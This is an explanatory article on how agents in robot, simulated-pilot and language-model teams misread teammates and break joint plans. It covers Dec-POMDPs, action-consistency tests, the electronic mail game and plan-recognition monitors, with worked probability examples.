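# How agents misread their teammates, and how this breaks joint plans

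## What a joint plan requires, and three ways of misreading a teammate

In research on robots and software agents, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and a team is a group of agents with a common goal. Teams often depend on a joint plan, which gives each agent one or more actions and reaches the goal only if those actions fit together. Such a plan can fail even when every member wants it to succeed and can do its part, because one member is wrong about the situation or about what a teammate is doing. Researchers have documented these failures in simulated pilots, soccer-playing programs and, more recently, teams of language-model agents.

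*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes two such incidents in a battlefield simulator, involving a team of three synthetic helicopter pilots, one scout and two attackers. The team had to fly to a way-point, a fixed position on the route, where the attackers were to land and wait while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. In one run, a sensor failed and one attacker did not register the way-point. The other attacker landed, but the one with the failed sensor flew on towards the enemy with the scout. In another run, all three pilots reached the way-point and the scout found the enemy, but one attacker never received the message to join the scout. It stayed behind indefinitely while the other two continued the mission.

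None of the pilots noticed that anything had gone wrong. Each took the others to be acting in coordination with it, since no message had arrived to suggest otherwise. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulation and from simulated soccer, and in none of them did the agents involved detect their error. By a preliminary count, upwards of 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown between agents of this kind. People watching the display usually spotted the trouble quickly, because an attacker that flies on after its partner has landed looks wrong even to someone who does not know the plan. (Methods that let agents draw the same inference come later.)

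Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists nine such breakdowns from exercises in the same simulations in 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, and the team, unaware, planned a long detour to avoid it.

A malfunction in a single machine does not fully explain these failures. The missed way-point did begin with a broken sensor, but the pilot with that sensor followed its rules correctly. Its plan was to fly the route until it sighted the enemy, detected the way-point or received an order to halt. It had registered none of these, so it kept flying. Its partner had detected the way-point, so it landed. Each pilot acted correctly given what it had observed, but their actions did not fit together.

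That is a coordination failure, an outcome worse than the team could have reached, caused by actions that do not fit together rather than by opposed goals. A mission can also fail without a coordination failure. Kaminka and Tambe also consider a run in which the scout never finds the enemy, and the mission makes no progress even though all three pilots agree on the waiting plan and keep following it.

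### What holds a team together

Ordinary traffic is coordinated by signs and rules, but it isn't teamwork. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of a convoy to work out what else a team needs. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and both know that the other does. The plan can still fail. If A makes a turn, B may conclude that A has lost the way and make other plans. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

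Their answer is a joint commitment. The drivers keep the goal until they mutually believe that it has been reached or cannot be, where mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other does, and so on. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is finished or hopeless may stop pursuing it, but then takes on the goal of letting the other know. Until B signals otherwise, A can keep assuming that B is following.

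This explains why members of a team talk to each other and shows where the helicopter teams were vulnerable. A member must report only what it has found out. The attacker that missed the way-point had found out nothing, so it had nothing to report, and its silence was indistinguishable from that of a pilot following the plan. The lost radio message violates another condition, that agents can always arrive at the correct mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume this for simplicity and set aside the case in which communication is impossible.

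### Failing together and working against each other

A small payoff table can define a common goal exactly. Suppose the scout has called for both attackers, and each attacker can join or stay. Each cell of the table holds one number because the whole team receives the same payoff. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Attacker 2 joins | Attacker 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1 joins** | 10 | −10 |
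| **Attacker 1 stays** | −10 | 0 |

Both pilots prefer the top left cell, but what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that attacker 1 gives to attacker 2 joining. Joining is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and staying is worth −10*p*, so joining is better whenever *p* is above one third. If attacker 1 puts the probability at 0.9 when 0.6 would be accurate, it joins anyway, so the error doesn't change the outcome. If it puts the probability at 0.2, it stays, and if attacker 2 joins, the team gets −10 instead of the 10 both pilots wanted.

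Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish "miscoordination", in which agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour, from conflict, in which agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. For pure miscoordination, they require the agents' objectives to be identical, not just symmetric. Two agents that each want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric objectives, but they are rivals. Their objectives would be identical if they could win the prize only as a team. Human teammates rarely meet this standard, since a player who wants the team to win may also want to score the winning point. Designers can much more easily give software agents exactly the same goal.

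Agents with the same goal still have to settle on one of several good plans. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two GPT-3.5 models, now long superseded, that had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters built in the clash, so the result is little evidence of how often incompatible habits arise in practice. It does show how badly such habits can disrupt a joint plan, even when both drivers have the same goal.

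### A model of teams that see different things

The payoff table covers a single decision with no hidden information. Real joint plans run over many steps, and each agent sees only part of what is going on. The usual model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the actions taken. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate the model with two robots pushing a box, where sending messages takes time they could spend pushing.

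At each step every agent chooses an action, using only what it has itself observed so far. The actions jointly change the world. Each agent then receives a new observation of its own, and the team receives one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the components:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states, meaning the true conditions the world can be in, with a probability for each as the starting state;
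- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions;
- a reward function, which gives the team a single number for the state and the actions;
- a set of possible observations for each agent;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the state they led to;
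- a horizon, the number of steps, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (most uses need only one of these two).

An observation is whatever reaches an agent at a step, such as a sensor reading or a radio message. Both helicopter faults are therefore part of the observation function. With some probability a pilot at the way-point observes nothing, and with some probability a message from the scout does not arrive. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history of observations. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

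Joint planning would be fairly easy if every agent could see the full state. The team could work out the best combination of actions for each state and give each member its part. When observations are private, the number of possible plans grows very quickly. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps, so a pair of such agents has 16,384 joint policies. With a fourth step, the pair has more than one billion. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the general problem for two or more agents in polynomial time, and that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle that poses much the same problem as joint planning. Each of two agents sees one position on a grid and picks a tile for it without seeing the other's position, and the pair avoids a penalty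 only if both tiles could belong to one consistent pattern.

A lone agent has a way to keep its history manageable, which is to condense everything it has seen into a belief: the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world. It updates them by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *o*,

P(*h* | *o*) = P(*o* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*o* | *h*′) P(*h*′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *h*′ under consideration, *h* included. The belief after the observation depends on the belief before it, P(*h*), and on how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, P(*o* | *h*).

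The attacker with the broken sensor could have applied the rule to its partner's behaviour. Suppose it thought the probability of having reached the way-point was 0.1, then saw the other attacker land. Pilots nearly always land at the way-point (say 0.9) and seldom land elsewhere (say 0.05), though headquarters can order a halt. The probability of having reached the way-point then rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. The partner's behaviour would thus have given the attacker much, though not all, of the information a working sensor provides.

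An agent in a team has to consider both the state of the world and what its teammates have seen, because their actions depend on what they have seen. A lone agent's history can be summed up in a single estimate of the world's state, but according to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), such an estimate is not generally available in a Dec-POMDP, even when the agent knows its teammates' policies. The problem is harder when it doesn't know them, which may be the case if different people built the agents or the agents learned separately.

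### Lybäck's three errors

A convenient division of what can go wrong comes from a master's thesis on diversity in robot soccer teams. Lybäck (1999), in *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, names three errors that upset teamwork:

- **Misperceiving events.** An agent has a wrong or missing observation of what is happening, and so misclassifies what others do: it assigns their behaviour to the wrong action, plan or intention.
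- **Misjudging experience.** Agents that have learned differently misjudge what the others have been through and how it affects their decisions.
- **Misunderstanding strategy.** An agent is mistaken about the strategy or tactics that its teammates have chosen.

Lybäck proposed the division in passing, while recommending norms and agreements as remedies, and did not test it. The thesis's experiment varied the positions and offensiveness of simulated soccer players and compared goal differences over three games per team. It did not measure what the players perceived or inferred, and Lybäck stated that it gave no empirical support to the thesis's theories. The categories overlap, since misunderstood strategy is partly a result of the other two errors, but they are still useful because they call for different fixes. For example, a better sensor helps an agent that misperceives events, but not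 one that perceives them correctly and is mistaken about how its partner was trained.

An attacker that fails to see its partner land has no observation to update on with Bayes' rule, so its belief that the team is at the way-point stays at 0.1. A second attacker sees the landing but mistakes its partner for a novice that often lands for no reason. If it sets the probability of a landing elsewhere at 0.45 instead of 0.05, its belief rises only to about 0.18. A third may correctly conclude that the team is at the way-point but still expect its partner to take off again in a minute, because it is wrong about the rest of the plan.

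### From observation to outcome

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe a model of another agent as a function. It takes in some part of the interaction observed so far and returns a prediction, for instance of the other agent's next action or its current plan. The modelling agent then uses the prediction to choose its own action. An earlier step is easy to overlook. In robot soccer and in work alongside people, an agent often cannot observe directly which action another has chosen, and has to infer it from changes in the surroundings. The whole chain, with the places where errors enter, looks like this:

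| Step | What the agent does | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Receives sensor readings and messages | Misperceived events |
| Classification | Assigns a teammate's behaviour to an action or plan | Misclassification, after a misperception or a misjudgement of the teammate's experience |
| Prediction | Works out what the teammate will do next | Misjudged experience; misunderstood strategy |
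| Own action | Chooses what fits the prediction | None new, but earlier errors can change the choice |
| Joint outcome | Its action combines with the others' | Coordination failure, if the parts no longer fit |

The convoy example belongs one row below the helicopters in the table. Driver A sees that B has pulled over but takes this to mean that B knows the way. A therefore predicts that B will get home alone and drives off, leaving B at the roadside with a broken car.

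Teams of language models fail at similar points. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that a planning agent and an acting agent can interpret the state of a task differently even when the actor follows its assigned sub-goal. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, one of the main causes of breakdown is that agents fail to model what their partners are doing.

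An error that enters the chain may not reach the end. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports populations of agents that coordinated well while interpreting each other's signals differently. This may happen because a wrong belief does harm only when it changes an action. In the payoff table, attacker 1 joins at any *p* above one third, so mistaking one such value for another doesn't change its action. But a change in the payoffs or the situation can move the threshold and make the same misreading harmful.

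The chain also loops, because each agent's actions are what its teammate observes next. Levesque and colleagues noticed that this can spoil a plan before anyone has misread anything. Suppose B's car is in trouble. B may know that A is a careful and considerate driver, but B cannot be sure how A will interpret a roadside stop, and so may keep driving when B should pull over.

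## When teammates hold different pictures of the situation

Two agents can want the same outcome, reason correctly and still set off on different plans, because each has planned from what it alone has observed. Their beliefs are then inconsistent, meaning that they rest on different observations. Most planning methods for robot teams rule this out by assuming that the robots have pooled all their data before they plan. Kundu, Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, object that this takes more communication than many teams can manage. Without it, each robot may carry out half of a different plan. (Teams of language-model agents that fail to merge what they have learned run a similar risk, as a later section describes.)

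### Two corridors

Suppose two robots have to leave a building by one of two corridors. One corridor is safe and the other is blocked, and at the start each is equally likely to be the safe one. Each robot has a sensor that correctly identifies the safe corridor 80% of the time, and the two sensors err independently. The team scores 10 if both robots enter the safe corridor, −2 if both enter the blocked one, and −10 if they split up.

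If robot 1's sensor indicates the left corridor, robot 1 assigns a probability of 0.8 to the left being safe. It then values going left together at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, going right together at 0.4, and splitting up at −10, so it goes left. If robot 2's sensor indicates the right corridor, robot 2 goes right by the same reasoning. Each robot has carried out its half of a good plan, but they have split up, which both ranked last.

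| Sensor readings | Probability | Each follows its own reading | Both follow robot 1's reading | Both share readings, with a fixed tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.64 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only robot 1's correct | 0.16 | −10 | 10 | 4 on average |
| Only robot 2's correct | 0.16 | −10 | −2 | 4 on average |
| **Average payoff** | | **3.12** | **7.6** | **7.6** |

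Robots that follow their own readings split up 32% of the time and average 3.12, although each expected 7.6. That estimate was correct for the plan in which both robots go the same way, but it left out the chance that the other robot had a different plan.

Sharing the second reading doesn't improve robot 1's choice here. If the readings agree, they support the choice it would have made anyway, and if they conflict, the odds are even. The whole gain over 3.12 therefore comes from moving together. Robots that ignored their sensors and always went left would average 4, which also beats 3.12. The sensors would have to be right about 83% of the time before the robots did better by each following its own reading.

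### A teammate in the wrong place

The corridor robots disagree about the building, but an agent may also be wrong about where its teammate is. How much this error matters depends on how closely the agent's policy links its movements to the teammate's. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes a way to measure that link, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the main experiment, three predators learned by reinforcement learning to chase one prey around a square arena two units wide. After training, the experimenters shifted the position at which one predator perceived a teammate, without changing the rest of its input. They then compared the velocity it chose with the one it chose when it perceived the teammate correctly.

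They set the sizes of the shifts at the 30th, 40th, 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles of the agents' relative positions in ordinary play. The 50th percentile amounts to no shift. They applied each shift horizontally, vertically and in both directions at once. Each predator had two teammates, so this gave up to 30 altered inputs per predator at every time step, excluding any that put the teammate outside the arena. In a second task, two reconnaissance agents tried to reach a goal before a turret hit them, and the shifts were about 0.15 and 0.3 units either way.

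The measure is the percentage change in velocity, 100 × (original − altered) / original, averaged over the horizontal and vertical components. For example, if a predator's horizontal velocity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, that component's change is 20%. A change shows that the predator was steering partly by its teammate, so misperceiving the teammate changes where it goes. If its velocity stays the same, the misperception does no harm at that moment.

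In both tasks, Zaroukian and colleagues could use these changes to compare how strongly the agents influenced one another's movements. A tiny change in velocity becomes a very large percentage when the original velocity is close to zero, so they removed outliers. They calculated each altered action from the positions in the undisturbed run, so the method shows whether a misperception changes an agent's action, but not how often the prey then escapes.

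### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the facts

The corridor robots don't always need to share everything to avoid splitting up. Suppose earlier evidence shared by both robots puts the probability that the left corridor is safe at 0.9. If one robot then reads "left", its estimate rises to about 0.97, and if the other reads "right", its estimate falls to about 0.69. Both still prefer to go left together. Kundu and colleagues call such robots action-consistent, because they select the same joint action even if they assign it different values.

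Their robots rank joint actions with an objective function. For a robot with belief *b*, considering a sequence *a* of joint actions over the next *L* steps, it is

J(*b*, *a*) = E[ρ₀(*b*₀, *a*₀) + … + ρ_{L−1}(*b*_{L−1}, *a*_{L−1}) + ρ_L(*b*_L)].

Here ρ is the team's reward at each step, *b*₀ is the current belief *b*, and each later *b* is the belief the robot would have by that step. E is the average over everything the two robots might observe. The reward can depend on the belief, so a team can get more reward by becoming more certain. Inconsistent beliefs change J because the robots average over different forecasts of what they will observe, and because even the same future observation would leave them with different beliefs.

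Before acting, each robot runs a test called VERIFYAC. From robot 1's side, it goes as follows:

1. Robot 1 finds the best joint action given everything it has observed or received.
2. It goes through every reading that robot 2 might have taken but not shared. For each, it works out the belief robot 2 would have without robot 1's unshared readings, and the joint action robot 2 would then prefer.
3. It goes through every unshared reading that robot 1 itself might have taken, as far as robot 2 knows, and works out which joint action each would lead robot 1 to prefer.

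If the same joint action comes out best every time, robot 1 carries out its part without sending anything. The second step assures robot 1 that robot 2 will choose the same action, and the third step gives robot 2 the same assurance about robot 1. Both robots are now checking the same two sets of possible readings, so if one passes the test, the other does too, and neither has to reason further about what the other thinks.

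The test passes when the odds are 0.9, because every possible reading favours going left. It fails when the odds are even, because a robot that reads "right" would prefer to go right.

When the test fails, a procedure called ENFORCEAC makes the robots share data. A robot sends some of its own unshared readings if the third step finds a reading that would favour another action. It doesn't have to ask for its partner's readings, because the partner will send them if its own test finds a problem with them. A robot also sends data if all its partner's possible readings favour one action and its own reading favours another. Both robots then run the test again. The procedure must end, because in the worst case they share everything and have the same belief.

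In the corridor with even odds, each robot sends its reading. If the readings conflict, both plans are equally good, and the robots choose between them using a tie-break rule they both know. The robots average 7.6. Kundu and colleagues point out that a fixed rule such as "always go left" would also guarantee that the robots agree, but the action they agree on could be arbitrarily bad.

This approach takes a lot of computation because the number of possible reading sequences grows exponentially with the time since the robots last pooled their data. If a sensor has four possible readings, five steps without communication leave 1,024 sequences to check for each robot.

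### How well the test works

Kundu and colleagues first tried the method in a simulated search for disaster victims. Two robots moved around a grid, and each could check its current cell for a victim, with a 25% chance of error. The team's reward rose as its uncertainty about the grid fell. Over 200 planning steps, robots that never communicated chose different joint actions from each other 86.5 to 90% of the time, depending on their starting beliefs. Robots that shared everything at every step sent 400 messages and never disagreed.

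ENFORCEAC also eliminated disagreement, using an average of 238 to 250 messages. This is a reduction of 37.5 to 40.5%, although the paper's text gives 40 to 60%. Planning took 13 to 18 seconds per run instead of just over one second. Any difference between the chosen joint actions counts as a disagreement here, however little it harms the team.

A relaxed version of the test weights each possible reading by its probability. It lets a robot act if its chosen joint action is the most likely result in the second and third steps, or if that action's probability in those steps exceeds a set threshold. With the lowest threshold tested, the robots sent only 167 to 175 messages and disagreed on at most about 1% of steps. But when the robots went longer without communicating, they had more possibilities to check, and one set of runs averaged almost seven minutes.

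The evidence from real robots is weaker. It comes from camera data that small wheeled robots collected indoors, where two robots had to map their surroundings and work out their own positions. The experiment covered only the relaxed test, which relied on samples because a camera can produce infinitely many possible readings. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The objective rewards certainty about the robots' final positions and, to a lesser extent, closeness to their goals.

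| Method | Rounds of communication | Visual observations sent | Planning sessions with different joint actions | Final objective (robot 1 / robot 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 24.0 | 448 | 0% | 12.6 / 12.7 |
| Relaxed test, threshold 0.8 | 15.5 | 367 | 23.6% | 9.4 / 8.4 |
| Relaxed test, threshold 0.25 | 14.3 | 349 | 25.1% | 8.9 / 8.3 |
| Relaxed test, threshold 0.1 | 13.8 | 342 | 31.0% | 8.9 / 7.7 |
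| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 38.2% | 5.6 / 6.1 |

Even at the strictest setting, the robots chose different joint actions in almost a quarter of their planning sessions, while sending only 18% fewer visual observations than under full sharing. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points at that setting. The method clearly did better than no communication, but its perfect record in simulation does not show that robots with cameras will do as well.

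### When both robots agree on the wrong corridor

Two robots can pass the test and still choose badly. Suppose the shared evidence again puts the left corridor at 0.9, but both sensors indicate the right corridor. Each robot still puts the left at 0.69, so both go left. If they had pooled their readings, they would have put the left at only 0.36 and gone right. The test guarantees that an action is best by each robot's own belief, but not that it is best given everything the team has observed.

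In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025), agents look for the joint action that would be best given the team's combined data, which no single agent has in full. An agent adds each of its partner's possible readings to its own data and works out the best joint action in each case. This gives every joint action a probability of being the team's best choice. The agent selects the most likely one if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise communicates. It also calculates how likely its partner is to select the same action using the same method.

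In the corridor, a robot that reads "right" would estimate a probability of about 0.62 that going left is best for the team. With a threshold of 0.7, it would communicate before moving, the precaution that VERIFYAC omits.

The agents may share data even after they have settled on an action. An agent that carries out the right action can still end up with a poor picture of the situation, because it lacks its partner's readings. Shimron and Indelman therefore have it estimate how much its expected performance would change with those readings, and communicate if the gap is large. (A more general rule, which weighs a message's benefit against its cost, comes in the section on repairs.)

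In a test of the new method, two simulated agents looked for fires in a grid of four cells. Each had privately observed that the cell to the right of their starting point was empty. Based only on its own data, each agent still rated that cell the most worthwhile to inspect, so the earlier method sent both there. The two observations together made the cell below a better choice, and the new method sent both agents there instead. When scored using all the data, the team averaged −1.37 with the earlier method and −1.31 with the new one, the same as when the agents shared everything they had observed.

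In a 16-cell grid, the new method scored −7.45 and the earlier one −7.55. Both used about an eighth of the communication that full sharing required, and with either method the agents still chose different joint actions in about a quarter of planning sessions. The gain of 0.10 is small compared with the spread of over 0.4 between runs, so the worked cases support the method better than the averages do.

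Both methods cover only two agents and need each agent to know how the other's sensors and planning work. They also assume that messages arrive instantly and intact. When Kundu and colleagues blocked communication on 30 of the 200 steps in their search simulation, the robots disagreed again. Robots using ENFORCEAC chose different joint actions on 16 steps on average, compared with 21 for robots that normally shared everything.

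### Why confirmations never settle the matter

A sender on an unreliable channel may not know whether its message got through. The receiver can confirm it, but then the receiver doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. If the sender confirms the confirmation, the sender is again left not knowing whether its message arrived. The agents are trying to reach common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This resembles the convoy drivers' mutual belief.

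Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of such knowledge can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge. Two players have to coordinate, but only one learns which of two situations they are in. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain the result with two generals. General 1 learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared, a message goes to general 2, and each message that arrives triggers a confirmation, until one is lost. Every message has the same small probability *e* of being lost.

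A general who joins a successful attack gets 1, and a general who attacks alone or attacks a prepared enemy loses a large amount *M*. A general who stays put gets 0, whatever happens to the other.

Suppose general 1 sends the first message and hears nothing back. Either the message was lost, with probability *e*, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the message itself was lost is

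*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 / (2 − *e*).

This probability is always more than one half, and is about 0.503 when the loss rate is 1%. A more reliable channel makes silence rarer, but when silence occurs, the sender still has to treat the two messages as almost equally likely to have been lost.

The rest of the argument goes through the messages one at a time. If general 2 has received nothing, then most likely the enemy is prepared and nobody sent a message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* assigns a probability of 0.51 to the situation in which no message is sent. If 1% of messages are lost, a player who has received nothing should put the probability of that situation at about 99%, so general 2 does not attack.

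If general 1 hears nothing back, it thinks general 2 probably received nothing and will stay, so general 1 stays too. If general 2 receives the first message but no reply to its confirmation, then by the same formula the confirmation was probably lost. In that case general 1 is staying, so general 2 stays too. The argument repeats for any number of delivered messages, so neither general ever attacks, even if both know that the enemy is unprepared.

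Morris (2000) shows in *Faulty Communication* that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### Protocols that accept a small risk

The conclusion is much more encouraging for agents with a common goal. An unreliable channel still rules out perfect coordination, in which the generals sometimes attack but never alone. But a team can usually accept a small chance of failure, and Morris and Shin show that a simple protocol then works well. General 1 attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and general 2 attacks if at least one message has arrived. When the enemy is unprepared, they fail to attack together only if the first message is lost.

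Whether general 1 should attack depends on its payoff for staying put. Suppose *M* = 10, each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and general 1 has heard nothing back. If general 2 is following the protocol, attacking is worth about −4.53 to general 1. If general 1 cares only about its own division, staying is worth 0, so it should stay. If the generals share one payoff, staying is worth about −4.97, because general 2 may have received the message and be attacking alone, so general 1 should attack. Both generals must have settled on the protocol beforehand, though, because if general 1 expected general 2 to stay in any case, it should stay too.

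When the enemy is unprepared, this protocol is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average, compared with 1 under perfect communication. But with a 10% loss rate its value is −0.1, and the generals would do better never to attack. They could fix this by sending three copies of the first message. If copies are lost independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.001, and the value rises to about 0.99.

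Generals with separate payoffs can also coordinate an attack if they do without confirmations. General 1 sends one message and expects no reply, so hearing nothing back doesn't change its 0.99 probability that the message arrived. If general 2 attacks when it receives the message, general 1's expected payoff from attacking is 0.89.

A mediator can achieve something similar by informing both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that the players can then coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough. The failure rate they can tolerate depends on the payoffs. If messages are lost independently, a player who has received the mediator's message can be almost sure that the other has too.

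TCP, a standard protocol for reliable transmission over the internet, also cuts the chain of confirmations short. Two computers exchange three messages to open a connection, and the one that sent the third can start transmitting data before getting confirmation that the message arrived. The computers resend anything that goes missing.

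## Working out what a teammate is doing from what can be seen

An agent that receives no messages can still learn from watching its teammates. The pilot with the failed sensor, for example, could have inferred from its partner's landing that something was wrong. Working out an agent's plan from its visible behaviour is called plan recognition.

Plan recognition is a form of classification. The observer has a library of plans its teammate might be following, with a description of the behaviour each would produce. It compares what it sees with these descriptions and keeps the plans that fit. It will misclassify the behaviour if the teammate's real plan is missing from the library, and may do so if several plans produce the same behaviour, as in the helicopter team.

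### Why forward flight fits two plans

Kaminka and Tambe's pilots choose their actions from a hierarchy of plans, with the whole mission at the top. Below it are the team plans, which all three pilots are supposed to follow together. Each team plan leads to individual plans, such as flying low or waiting on the ground. Four of the team plans matter here:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
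| Fly the route (F) | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the way-point (W) | Land | Flies ahead |
| Join the scout (J) | Fly | Lands or hovers |
| Halt on orders from headquarters (H) | Land | Lands |

Kaminka and Tambe use an algorithm called RESL to match behaviour to these plans. The observer keeps one copy of the hierarchy for each teammate, and RESL processes each copy as follows:

1. It marks every plan as not matching.
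2. It compares the teammate's speed, altitude and other visible behaviour with what each plan would produce, and marks the plans that fit.
3. It passes the marks up the hierarchy. A plan matches if one of the plans below it does, and fails if none of them do.

This leaves a set of complete paths from the mission down to the visible behaviour, each of which is a possible explanation.

Suppose all three pilots have reached the way-point and switched to W. The scout flies ahead at low altitude, which fits W but also F, because the team may fly low along the route. The attackers land, which fits both W and H. With two possible explanations for each pilot, an outside observer has eight for the team. Only one is correct, and several of the others imply that the team has split up. RESL stores a list of explanations for each pilot rather than every combination, so its storage grows only in proportion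 to the size of the team.

### How much evidence justifies stepping in

RESL lists the plans that fit but does not assign them probabilities, which Bayes' rule can do. Suppose an attacker has landed at the way-point and sees its partner flying on. Before looking, the attacker put the probability that its partner had missed the way-point at 0.05. A pilot that has missed the way-point flies on with probability 0.95. A pilot that has detected it is still in the air with probability 0.10, perhaps because it is looking for a place to land.

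The odds that the partner missed the way-point start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The partner is 9.5 times as likely to fly on if it missed the way-point as if it didn't, so seeing it fly on raises the odds to 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Although the evidence is strong, missed way-points are so rare that the partner is still twice as likely not to have missed this one. A second, independent observation of the partner flying on multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, to 4.75 to 1, or 83%.

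Another glance a second later would not be independent evidence, because a pilot looking for a place to land will probably still be looking. It would add little, and the probability would stay near 33%. The attacker would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as its partner's answer to a radio call.

Whether 33% is enough to step in depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real failure. Stepping in costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and staying quiet costs *pM*. Stepping in is therefore better when

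*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker should wait for the second look. If missing a failure is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2 and one look is enough. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as missing a failure, the threshold is 0.9 and even two looks are too few. The formula assumes that stepping in repairs the failure and that waiting does no harm. Waiting does do harm when a partner is flying towards the enemy, which is a reason to act sooner.

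False alarms can annoy human teammates. *TanCRAFT* (2026) is about warning people of mistakes while they assemble tangram pieces. A warning has to come early enough to redirect the piece, but people often move a piece around to try it out, so their movements don't clearly show where they will put it. The paper cites work by Mannem and colleagues in which a robot's questions could make the robot seem less helpful even when the questions hardly affected performance.

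### One monitor or several

Kaminka and Tambe's failure detector checks only whether the pilots agree on the team plan, and it doesn't use probabilities. When several explanations fit the pilots' observed behavior, it ranks them by coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans the explanation assigns to them. An explanation that assigns three pilots the same plan has a coherence of 3, and one that assigns them three different plans has a coherence of 1.

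A monitor that always picks the most coherent explanation never raises a false alarm. If the pilots agree, the true explanation has the highest possible coherence, so the monitor picks either that explanation or another in which they all agree. But it can miss a disagreement if the pilots' behaviour also fits a single shared plan. A monitor that picks the least coherent explanation never misses a disagreement, but it raises false alarms.

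No fixed rule based on coherence alone can avoid both errors. Suppose the monitor is following F, and its teammate's behaviour fits both F and W. The monitor has to choose between the same two explanations whether the teammate is following F or W. A fixed rule picks the same explanation each time, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

Kaminka and Tambe tried these rules on the eight possible combinations of pilots detecting or missing the way-point. In six of them, the pilots end up on different plans.

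| Monitor | Explanation chosen | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most coherent | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | Least coherent | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout | Most coherent | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

An attacker could also keep both the most and the least coherent explanations and check with its teammates only when the two conflict. It would then have to check in four of the eight cases.

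The attacker's two misses come from the scout's ambiguous flight. In one of them, both attackers have landed at the way-point, but the scout has missed it and is still following F. The attackers see the scout flying ahead, as it should under W, so they notice nothing wrong. The scout knows that it is following F and that the attackers should also be flying under F, so when it sees them on the ground, it can tell that there is a disagreement. In the experiment, the scout guessed that the attackers were following H when they were following W. It was still right about the disagreement, because neither plan is F.

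Several monitors can therefore succeed with a single, possibly wrong, guess about each teammate. Kaminka and Tambe prove that when all members monitor this way, the team detects every disagreement without false alarms, as long as every pair of team plans has a "key agent", a member whose behaviour under one plan cannot be mistaken for its behaviour under the other. The helicopter team meets this condition because no two rows in the table of plans are the same.

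To prove this, suppose one pilot is following F and another W. Whatever plan the key agent for that pair of plans is following, its behaviour fits at most one of F and W. So at least one of the two pilots sees behaviour that doesn't fit its own plan and raises the alarm. If the key agent is one of the two, the other pilot notices. There are no false alarms because every pilot picks the most coherent explanation.

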